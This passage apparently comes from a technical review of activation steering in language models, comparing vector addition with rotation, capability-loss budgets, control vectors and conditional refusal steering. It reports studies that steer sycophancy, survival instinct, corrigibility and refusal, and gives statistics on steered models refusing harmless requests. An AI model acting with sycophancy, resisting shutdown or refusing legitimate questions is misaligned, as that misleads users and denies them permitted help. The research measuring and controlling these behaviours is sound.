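| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.7% | 61.4% | 0.119 | 0.129 | 28.2 | 68.5 |

In the first three models, the method that reduced toxicity more also had higher perplexity. It may have just steered harder, since the comparison didn't match the methods on angle. Qwen is the only model with a clear winner, addition.

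Dalili and colleagues also added the same gate to four steering methods, including addition and Spherical Steering, to switch steering off for prompts unlike the examples used to compute the steering vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, all four gated methods kept accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge close to the unsteered level, but the gate lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. A gate can evidently protect a model's other abilities with both addition and rotation.

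### Does Angular Steering change the length?

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, blame the failures of Angular Steering partly on length. They argue that its usual formula, the one for h′ above, fails to preserve the activation's length, and they use a rotation matrix instead:

h′ = ( I − b₁b₁ᵀ − b₂b₂ᵀ + [b₁ b₂] R_θ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ ) h

Here R_θ is the two-dimensional matrix for rotation by θ. Dang and Ngo prove that this version preserves length. It leaves h − p unchanged and rotates p without changing its length. Since the two parts are perpendicular, the squared length of the result is ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖².

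Their proof against the usual formula takes θ = 0, where they expect no change. The formula then gives h − p + ‖p‖b₁, which equals h only if p already points along b₁. They wrongly conclude from this that the length changes as well. The usual formula replaces p with a vector of the same length in the same plane, so it preserves the length of h too. For example, take h = (3, 4, 12), with the first two coordinates as the plane. The in-plane part (3, 4) has length 5, so the formula gives (5, 0, 12), and both vectors have length 13.

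Vu and Nguyen give two versions of the rotation, which differ in what θ means. The usual formula rotates p to the angle θ, while the matrix rotates it by θ. If two tokens have in-plane angles of 30 and 150 degrees, rotating both to 90 degrees removes the difference between them, while rotating both by 90 degrees gives 120 and 240 degrees, which preserves it.

This undermines the experiment that Dang and Ngo offer as evidence for preserving length. They ran both versions at the same layers and with the same θ in three models. The matrix changed the models' refusal behaviour on most test prompts, while the usual formula changed it on almost none. But they had chosen θ to suit the matrix, and the same θ gives activations a different direction under the usual formula. A fair test would search for the best θ for each version, but it still would not show whether preserving length matters, because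 both versions preserve it.

The full Selective Steering method, which also limits the rotation to layers that pass a separation test, still performed well. Dang and Ngo tested it on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, at 36 angles each. The perplexity of its text never exceeded their limit of 2, while that of Angular Steering's text often did, especially in small models. Low perplexity is weak evidence of quality because repetitive text is also easy to predict, but Selective Steering usually produced less repetition too. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of repeated four-word sequences, averaged over all angles, was 82% with Angular Steering and 2% with Selective Steering.

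Selective Steering also preserved capabilities. With each method at the angle where it affected refusal most, Gemma 2 2B solved 69% of 100 school mathematics problems under Selective Steering, compared with 70% unsteered, 8% under adaptive Angular Steering and none under plain Angular Steering. The choice of layers probably explains much of the difference between methods. When Dang and Ngo applied the same matrix at every layer, it controlled refusal less well than at the selected layers, although it preserves length in both cases.

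### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva ran the test that this dispute needs: they held the direction of the steered activation fixed and changed only its length. They write an activation of length r as

h = r ( γ₀ v̂ + √(1 − γ₀²) n )

where n is a unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to v̂. This part holds everything in the activation other than the concept. They then compare six operations:

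| Operation | Steered activation | Keeps the length? | Gives every token the same score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αv̂ | no | no |
| Addition, then rescaling | r (h + αv̂)/‖h + αv̂‖ | yes | no |
| Matched addition | h + αv̂, with α set for each token to reach γ | no | yes |
| Rotation to a score | r ( γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) n ) | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | r ( cos φ′ v̂ + sin φ′ n ), with φ′ smaller than φ by a fixed amount | yes | no |
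| Rotation to a score, with norm scale β | βr ( γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) n ) | only if β = 1 | yes |

Rotation to a score is a simplified form of Spherical Steering. It has no gate, and it brings every token to the same concept score.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. They made each steering vector from 256 pairs of examples and edited the residual stream three quarters of the way up the model. For the operations that don't set a score directly, they searched for the strength that gave the same average score. They measured damage by perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and by accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

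Probes detected the concepts from the direction of activations rather than their length, even in Gemma 2 9B, whose activations vary most in length. On SST-2, probes for that model were 71.6% accurate on raw activations, 71.0% on normalized activations and 48.8% on lengths alone. Guessing gives about 50%.

Rescaling after addition made little difference to the target behaviour or to perplexity. Preserving length did not guarantee fluency. Rotation by a fixed angle and addition followed by rescaling both preserve length, but rotation had much higher perplexity at high scores. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this gap to differences in how far each method turns each token's activation. The first token may contribute to the gap, because its activation is extremely long, so a fixed coefficient turns it much less than a fixed angle does.

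Matched addition and rotation to a score give each token's activation exactly the same direction, so the resulting activations differ only in length. The two methods performed about equally well at low scores, but at high scores matched addition had much lower perplexity and usually higher MMLU accuracy, with a similar average effect on the target behaviour.

The norm scale β then isolates length completely. The table shows how many times higher perplexity was than in the unsteered model:

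| Concept score γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and 1.2 was the best value in every run. The effect on the target behaviour varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four values of β. This is strong evidence that length affects fluency independently of direction.

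The benefit of β = 1.2 has less practical importance, because it is large only where steering has already ruined the model. A text with a perplexity of 10 without steering would have a perplexity of about 1,500 at γ = 0.7 with the length preserved, and about 800 with β = 1.2. There is also no reason to steer that hard, since with the length preserved, the score for the target behaviour improved by only 3.5 points at γ = 0.7, compared with 6.0 at γ = 0.3 and 6.7 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.3, which gives most of the improvement in the target behaviour, β hardly matters.

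### What happens to the rest of the activation

Consider an activation of length 100 that steering moves from a concept score of 0.1 to 0.7, a turn of about 39 degrees:

| | Length | Component along v̂ | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 100 | 10 | 99.5 |
| Rotation | 100 | 70 | 71.4 |
| Rotation with β = 1.2 | 120 | 84 | 85.7 |
| Matched addition | 139 | 97.5 | 99.5 |

Rotation has to shrink the remaining content from 99.5 to 71.4 to add the concept without changing the length. Addition leaves that content at 99.5, and the length grows to about 139. A norm scale of 1.2 restores about half of what rotation removed, and a norm scale of 1.39 would reproduce matched addition exactly.

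The same calculation shows why the choice doesn't matter for weak steering. Moving this activation by addition lengthens it by only 4% for a score of 0.3 and by 15% for a score of 0.5.

The direction of the remaining content also affects perplexity. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned n by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), keeping the length and the concept score fixed, perplexity rose by a further 22% or so. The increase was largest when they turned n towards directions in which activations vary a lot.

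COAST, a newer operation that *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes, takes such directions into account. Like rotation to a score, it keeps the length and sets the concept score to a target. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST picks the direction x that minimizes

(x − ĥ)ᵀ Σ (x − ĥ)

The matrix Σ comes from a sample of ordinary activations and penalizes changes more heavily in directions where those activations are large. If Σ were the identity matrix, COAST would be the same as rotation to a score.

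### Why length matters if normalization removes it

All the steered activations in the table for length 100 have the same direction, so after normalization the next sublayer receives the same input from each. Yet in the experiments the longer activations led to much lower perplexity.

Aparin and Gaintseva's capacity hypothesis is that an activation with a larger norm has more room for content other than the concept. This fits the results but doesn't explain the mechanism. Increasing the norm doesn't change that content's share of the activation, so the benefit must arise later in the residual stream.

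A more specific explanation is that lengthening the activation makes the outputs of later layers smaller relative to it. This is an inference from the architecture, and they did not test it. If the remaining layers together add a vector of length 60 perpendicular to the activation, an activation of length 100 turns by 31 degrees, but one of length 139 turns by only 23 degrees.

Under strong steering, later layers receive inputs unlike any from training, so some of their outputs are probably harmful. Increasing the norm of the residual stream would dilute those outputs. Under weak steering, the later layers' outputs are mostly useful, so diluting them should do slight harm. The β experiment shows this pattern. Increasing the norm helped a great deal at γ = 0.7, but at γ = 0.1 it raised perplexity slightly, from 1.10 to 1.12 times the unsteered level.

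If this explanation is right, the benefit of β should also shrink when fewer layers follow the edit. It must vanish when the edit comes after the last layer, because only the final normalization remains. This would be easy to check, but Aparin and Gaintseva steered at a single depth, with eight layers remaining in Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can't show whether this happens.

### The dispute over preserving length

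Dang and Ngo conclude that preserving length is essential, and Aparin and Gaintseva that it can do harm. Their tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Dang and Ngo | Aparin and Gaintseva |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | refusal | truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity |
| Place of the edit | just after normalization, at selected layers | residual stream, at one layer |
| Part that turns | the part of the activation in a fixed plane | the whole activation |
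| Measure of fluency | perplexity of the steered model's own text | perplexity on existing text |
| Difference between the versions compared | the meaning of θ | length |

Only Aparin and Gaintseva varied length while holding direction fixed, so their result should count for more on this question, but it applies to the residual stream. After a normalization layer, nothing removes extra length before the sublayer uses the vector. An addition there that lengthened the vector by 39% would make the input to every MLP neuron 39% larger than it would be with the same direction at the original length. It would also increase attention scores by 94%, because both the query and the key grow, unless the model normalizes queries and keys again. Preserving length is therefore sensible there, although neither paper tested it against addition at a matched angle.

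Two other results seem to favour preserving length, but neither isolates its effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that perplexity fell from about 82 to 30 with a procedure that restores the activation's original length after addition. The procedure also caps the activation's component along the steering vector, which limits how far the activation turns, and the cap alone could explain the drop. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), rotation handled harmful prompts better than an additive update of matched size, but addition turns an activation less than a rotation of the same size does. Adding a perpendicular vector 70% as long as the activation turns it by 35 degrees, while rotating it along an arc of that length turns it by 40.

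### Which operation to use

Plain addition is good enough for steering in the residual stream at moderate strength, with concept scores up to about 0.3. In this range, preserving the activation's length barely changes perplexity, and addition needs no extra computation. If activation lengths vary a lot between tokens, scaling the coefficient to each token's length is better.

Matched addition is the better choice when every token has to reach the same concept score. It produces the same direction as rotating to that score, performs about as well at low scores and causes less damage at high ones. It can rotate the first token by a large angle, so that token should be excluded. For scores above about 0.5, lowering the target will usually help more than any change in length. Someone who needs a score that high can start with matched addition, or with rotation and β = 1.2. The best β may be higher,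 since 1.2 was the largest norm scale Aparin and Gaintseva tried.

A target score has another advantage over a fixed coefficient or angle for steering several layers. An activation that already has the target score needs no change, so later edits only correct drift. Fixed additions accumulate, and in Deng's twelve-layer experiment they more than tripled the length of the residual stream.

Rotation is better for edits just after a normalization layer. It is also safer in the rare case where an activation points almost exactly opposite to the steering vector. Addition would shrink such an activation to nearly zero, and the outputs of later layers would then be much larger than what remained.

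## Measuring when fluency and capability break down

At moderate strength, it makes little difference whether steering adds a vector to the activations or rotates them, but any steering operation ruins the text if it is strong enough. A model can lose accuracy while its text still looks fine, so reading a few answers isn't enough to find the strength at which the damage starts.

### What damage looks like

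Steered answers often stray from the topic before they stop being fluent. Yang and colleagues had a language model score answers from 0 to 2 for relevance to the instruction and, separately, for fluency. They compared thirteen methods on Gemma 2 2B, including prompting and fine-tuning, and relevance fell by more than fluency with every method. One learned steering method lost 0.48 points of relevance but only 0.07 of fluency. With an ordinary difference-of-means vector, relevance fell by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26, while the score for the target concept rose by 0.31.

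*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a restaurant review, where a Python script for collecting restaurant data counts as off-topic and "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" counts as incoherent.

At higher steering strengths, the model tends to repeat itself and may not stop at all. Raj found steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B that were still running after 4,096 tokens. At even higher strengths, the model gives much the same next-token probabilities whatever the user wrote.

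Lost accuracy has no fixed place in this sequence. It can come first, and only a test with known answers will reveal it.

The same setting can also reduce relevance and fluency more on unfamiliar inputs. When Yang and colleagues switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, outputs steered with the difference-of-means vector expressed the concept as strongly as before. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

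### How tokens, concepts and loss respond to strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how the effects of steering depend on α in a simplified language model. They make three main assumptions:

- A concept is a set of tokens. The sets don't overlap, and each prompt contains tokens from only one of them.
- The model consists of one vector per prompt and an unembedding matrix. It has no layers and no normalization.
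- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly.

The third assumption makes the mathematics short. Multiplying a prompt's vector by the unembedding matrix gives the logarithm of each token's true probability, up to a constant. A steering vector is a difference between averages of such vectors, so adding it raises the logit of token z in proportion to

M(z) = average of log p(z) after prompts with the concept − average of log p(z) after prompts without it

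The steered probability of the token is then

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Suppose the concept is "evil" and only three tokens can come next. Let M be 2 for "murder", 1 for "cold" and 0 for "the". The last column gives the average rise in cross-entropy loss over the tokens that actually follow.

| α | "murder" | "cold" | "the" | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0 |
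| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 4.91 |

The probability of "cold" rises and then falls. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average of M, weighted by the steered probabilities. That average rises with α, so it exceeds the M of one token after another, and those tokens begin to lose probability. Only the token with the highest M keeps gaining, and its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept also follows an S-shaped curve. They also show that tokens outside the concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so there is a range of α in which the concept is still gaining probability while unrelated words are losing it.

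For small α, the loss rises with the square of the coefficient:

rise in loss ≈ ½ α² Var(M)

Var(M) is the variance of M over possible next tokens, averaged over prompts. In the example it is 0.118, so the formula gives 0.015 at α = 0.5, compared with an exact value of 0.018. At α = 2 the formula gives 0.24, less than half the exact value of 0.53.

Because this simplified model has no normalization, its loss eventually rises in a straight line instead of levelling off as it does in a transformer.

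#### The test on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the curves on eleven models, measuring the loss on a million tokens of web text. The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and the others came from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

In every model, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 and plateaued at large α, as expected. The probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell as α increased.

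The S-shaped curve fitted less well. To measure it, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of twelve prompts at each steering strength, and asked another language model whether the concept was present. They report that the curve fitted more often than not. The curves for joy were cleaner than those for lying. One curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again, partly because the judge had counted loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad". Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of the early rise.

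The standard instruction was for the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. A string of gloomy nouns therefore counts as a success, and the curve can peak after the model has stopped being useful. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoided this by scoring quality separately. Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic. Larger coefficients made the intended kind more common but lowered the score for fluency and format, and this drop began at smaller coefficients for two of the seven kinds.

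Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps. The first is to find the largest value before the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to pick, below that value, the α that gives the strongest concept presence while keeping the rise in loss within a set limit.

### Whether steering always makes a model worse

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the quadratic formula that steering necessarily degrades global performance. This is true for their model because average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the data, so a model that already matches the data can only get worse.

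But the result concerns average prediction over all text, so steering could still improve prediction on some of it, as when Turner and colleagues' wedding vector lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings. The result also doesn't cover accuracy on a task. Sinii and colleagues more than doubled a model's score on mathematics problems by adding a single vector they had trained for that purpose.

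Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes slightly improved scores unrelated to the target concept. When they reversed the vector's direction, the improvements disappeared or turned into losses, so a small disturbance alone does not explain the gains. They suspect that the target concept overlaps inside the model with the concepts those scores measure.

A simple formula covers both cases. For small α, a score S changes roughly as

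S(α) ≈ S(0) + aα − bα²

For the average loss of a perfectly trained model, a is zero, and steering with either sign of α increases the loss. For a particular task, a can be positive. If a is 2 points and b is 4, the score rises by a quarter of a point at α = 0.25, returns to its starting value at α = 0.5, and drops below it at larger α. If α is negative, the score falls from the start. Such gains are small, and anyone who checks enough benchmarks will find a few by chance, so an apparent gain needs confirmation on new data.

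### Steering within a capability budget

If steering usually degrades a model somewhat, one can decide beforehand how much degradation to accept. Raj did this with Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Raj steered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems.

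The behaviour score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, when the model has to choose between two answers. For each behaviour and model, Raj

1. made steering vectors from 204 to 900 pairs of examples,
2. chose the layer on separate validation questions, without looking at capabilities,
3. tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at that layer, and measured accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation),
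4. picked the coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that stayed within the budget, and
5. froze that choice and tested it on new questions for both the behaviour and the capabilities.

The budgets were accuracy losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A coefficient met a budget only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy showed a drop no larger than the budget on all three benchmarks. If no coefficient both met the budget and moved the behaviour in the right direction, α was set to 0, which means no steering.

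Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 cases for each budget. A setting passed if the behaviour still shifted in the intended direction on new questions and all three capabilities stayed within budget.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
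| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Settings failed mostly because a capability that met the budget in the first test missed it in the second. The behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 steered cases at the 1-point budget. Across all 109 distinct settings, its average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones.

Some of those failures are probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The true accuracy is unchanged, but the lower end of the interval lies about one point below the measured change. If the allowed drop is 1 point, this harmless setting would pass a benchmark only about half the time, and all three benchmarks only about one time in eight. The 37.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many settings truly lower accuracy by more than a point, and the results at 3 points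 are more informative.

#### How strong the settings were

In this experiment, α = 1 adds a vector of average natural length. In other models, that length was about an eighth to a quarter of the activation's length. If the same holds here, the strongest settings had a relative strength η of 0.25 to 0.5 and turned activations by 14 to 27 degrees. Raj found no single safe value, because the usable range differed between models, behaviours and directions. At the 3-point budget, 12 of 14 cases survived in Qwen and 8 of 14 in Mistral.

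#### Capabilities outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, unchanged, on abilities that had not been used to choose them. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K test used only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, but the average fall was more than three times the budget.

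The type of task may explain the difference. Raj applied steering from the start of the answer, so it affects very few tokens on a multiple-choice question but every token of a worked solution, where one bad step can spoil the result. If steering added a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, it would spoil about 18% of the 200-token solutions that would otherwise be correct.

Steering one behaviour also shifted others. At η = 0.20, the average change in the other six scores was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths. The cosine between two steering vectors only weakly predicted how much steering with one would affect the other's behaviour.

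#### Free-form answers

A model's picks in two-way choices are weak evidence of what it will write. Raj had the steered models answer 24 open-ended questions for each of three behaviours. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being given information about which were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
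| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way the vector pointed, which looks more like general damage than control. The scores also leave out the worst failures, because Raj removed the questions that Llama 3.1 never finished answering. These were 7 of 24 questions when Raj steered it away from refusal and 5 of 24 when Raj steered it towards hallucination.

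### Control vectors

To check that the effect came from the vector's direction and not its size, Raj compared the real vector in each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, 20 of each. The last column gives the share of settings in which the real vector beat about 97.5% of the controls.

| Control | Average effect on the behaviour | Real vector clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
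| Vector from the same examples with randomly swapped labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random vector that disturbs unrelated outputs equally | 0.003 | 84% |

The average effect of the real vectors was 0.124, so the behaviour depended on their direction.

A random vector of equal length is the easiest control but a lenient one, since two vectors of the same length can disturb the output by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match the disturbance itself. They measure it with the KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering, on prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. For a small edit of coefficient c it is

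KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

The matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. The effects on behaviour are compared only after c has been adjusted for each vector so that the divergence is about 0.1.

Control vectors made from swapped labels can resemble the real vector, even though swapping labels seems like the strictest control because it preserves the examples and the whole procedure. Luo and colleagues found this when they tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. Of 320 vectors from swapped labels, a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they pointed in much the same direction.

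This happens because the individual differences share a direction. Random signs make their average much shorter, but much of what remains still lies along that direction, forwards or backwards, and rescaling makes it long again. The typical size of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

Here dᵢ is the difference for one pair of examples, u is the real vector's direction, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. For the vector in Qwen3 14B, A was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Using more pairs does not reduce this spread. A real vector that fails to beat this control may still be specific to its concept, so the 72% in Raj's experiment probably understates how often the vectors were specific to their concepts. It helps to report the cosines along with the result.

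Multiple-choice tests also need a control for answer labels, because a vector made from activations at the answer letter may encode the letter as well as the behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random ones under different answer formats. It reports an average standardized effect of 4.9 with the original labels, zero with the labels reversed, and 5.5 when the model gave the answer directly. Testing with a single labelling could therefore give a very misleading measure of a vector's effect.

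### Three explanations of the damage

#### Crowding out

Normalization shrinks the original content when a steering vector is added, but only slightly at the strengths in Raj's study. A perpendicular edit shrinks it by 2% at η = 0.2 and 11% at η = 0.5, which seems too little to explain a ten-point drop in mathematics by itself. Also, in Aparin and Gaintseva's norm-scale experiment, the damage changed while the direction of the steered activation stayed fixed, and that direction determines how much the original content shrinks at the next sublayer.

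#### Leaving the region seen in training

A model's later layers are trained only on activations that real text produces. Researchers often picture these activations as lying near a curved surface, or manifold, and suggest that steering does harm when it pushes activations off that surface.

Xu and colleagues build their account on this idea. They assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold, and they describe the decline with

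D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m is the steering multiplier, m₀ is the point where the path of steering meets the manifold, and L and p set the rate of decline. Curves based on D fitted their measurements closely, mostly with R² above 0.95, for steering vectors and for two kinds of fine-tuning in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The close fit is weak evidence for a manifold. The formula can match almost any smooth hump because it has separate values of m₀, L and p for each sign of m, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure the distance of any activation from a manifold. They also measure usefulness narrowly, as the total probability of two prepared answers, one with the concept and one with its opposite. This total falls even if the model switches to a good answer in different words.

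*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt could produce. This is true of tiny, harmless vectors as well as huge ones, so the result does little to explain when fluency and capability break down, which depends on how far the activation moves.

Experiments that change the steering path give better evidence. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering in a straight line moved activations far from a surface fitted to real ones, while steering along the surface gave outputs closer to those of an unsteered model. It's unclear how well this carries over to sycophancy or refusal, for which nobody has an equally simple surface.

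Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, show that later layers treat real activations differently from artificial ones. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared real activations with artificial ones that had the same mean and the same correlations between coordinates. The real activations usually got longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones often got shorter at first. At the best layer of each model, this change in length alone distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly.

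After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers pull a disturbed activation back towards a natural one. That would explain why models tolerate moderate steering. In their view, a successful edit moves the activation from one natural region, or basin, to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving a single token's activation into the basin for refusal was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. These experiments make it plausible that text breaks down when an activation ends up outside every basin, but they don't prove it.

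#### A few sensitive directions

Steering vectors of the same size can affect the output by very different amounts, depending on their direction. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, look for the most sensitive directions by choosing a token that would signal the desired behaviour and computing the curvature of its loss as the steering vector changes. To a first approximation, the curvature along a vector is the variance of the changes it makes to the logits. The same kind of variance determines the quadratic rise in loss in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory and the KL divergence in *SteerCheck*.

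In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the 15 most sensitive directions contained only 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length. Removing that part shortened the vector by less than 3% and barely changed its direction. But in Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions to between a quarter and a third of its original value. The trimmed vector also did better on the target behaviour in all 25 tests with generated text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the full vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the trimmed version raised it to 88–98%.

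Since the two vectors are almost equally long, crowding out can't explain the difference between them. But the original vectors were unusually poor. Azizi and colleagues made each from only 20 pairs of examples, and many pushed the behaviour the wrong way. Raj's vectors, made from at least 204 pairs, nearly always pushed it the right way. The divergence in Llama was also about 19 nats before trimming, so the steered and unsteered models' predictions had almost nothing in common. Trimming may help less with a good vector at a sensible strength.

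#### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can be true. Below η = 0.3, crowding out removes less than 5% of the original content, so the direction of the edit probably matters more. At η = 1 and above, any perpendicular vector removes at least 29%, whatever its direction. The following tests would separate the causes at a given η:

| Test | If crowding out dominates | If unfamiliar activations dominate | If sensitive directions dominate |
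|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random vector of equal length | same damage | similar damage, perhaps more | much less damage |
| Remove the vector's sensitive part, then restore its length | same damage | about the same damage | much less damage |
| Swap in a real activation from another prompt, at the same angle | same loss of original content | fluent text, perhaps off topic | depends on the direction |

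Of these tests, the random-vector test takes the least work. Raj already used such vectors but compared only their effect on the target behaviour. Running MMLU and GSM8K with them would show how much of the damage comes from the vector's size alone.

### A short test protocol

This protocol assumes that a first sweep has already narrowed down the layer and the range of η.

1. Set the budget before measuring anything. Include at least one task with long answers, such as worked mathematics, and every language the users will write in.
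2. Use enough questions. If steering changes whether a share f of the answers is correct, the margin of error is about 2√(f/n) for n questions. With f = 4%, a margin of one point takes about 1,600 questions and half a point takes 6,400.
3. Freeze the chosen coefficient before testing behaviour and capabilities on new questions. If it fails, report the failure. A new choice needs a new test set.
4. Besides the random vectors of equal length from the first sweep, use random vectors matched on KL divergence. Measure capabilities under both kinds, and under the reversed steering vector.
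5. Let the model write complete answers. Have separate judges score the concept, relevance and fluency without knowing which answers are steered, and check a sample by hand.
6. Record the length of the answers and their cross-entropy under the unsteered model, as *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does. Add the share of repeated phrases, which cross-entropy can miss.
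7. Compare the steered activations with the natural variation at the same position. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a study of Gemma 3, most pairs of natural activations at one position had a cosine above 0.997, which is an angle of 4 degrees. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 after its edits, or up to 8 degrees, so even a small turn can be large by this standard.

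### Signs that a setting is too strong

Any of these is a reason to lower the coefficient and test again:

- The most likely next tokens are the same for unrelated prompts.
- The concept score keeps rising while relevance or fluency falls.
- The vector and its reverse move the behaviour in the same direction, as with hallucination in Raj's free-form test.
- A random vector of equal length also changes the target behaviour.
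- More answers reach the length limit or repeat whole phrases.
- Accuracy holds on multiple-choice questions but falls on problems that need several steps.
- The behaviour gets weaker as the coefficient rises.

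## Relying on steering for refusal, honesty or persona

A steering vector that passes its tests still has to work on untested prompts, and often in later versions of the model. The best recent evidence concerns steering models to refuse harmful requests, stay honest, or adopt a persona. Much of the progress has come from steering only some prompts or tokens, because steering all of them by the same amount has had harmful side effects.

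### Refusal

The simplest way to strengthen refusal is to add a refusal vector on every prompt. This also makes the model refuse harmless requests, so newer methods try to steer only when a request looks harmful. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, compared four methods:

- AST adds the refusal vector on every prompt.
- CAST adds it only when the activations match a pattern typical of harmful prompts.
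- AdaSteer varies the strength according to how harmful the prompt appears from its activations.
- AlphaSteer computes the added vector from the activation itself, using a learned map that sends the activations of harmless prompts to nearly zero.

They started with prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from the unsteered models, 50 for each model. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the original request, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent context. The table gives averages over Qwen 2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B:

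| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 2% | – |
| AST | 90% | 48% | −16.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 85% | 17% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | 80% | 10% | −7.0 points |
| CAST | 73% | 20% | −1.3 points |

Unconditional steering is a poor trade-off here. AST stopped 5 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than AdaSteer, but refused nearly three times as many harmless neighbours. It would also have exceeded Raj's 5-point capability budget in all four models. The neighbours are designed to be hard cases, so needless refusals would be rarer in ordinary use, but they would mostly affect people with legitimate questions about subjects such as weapons, fraud or computer security.

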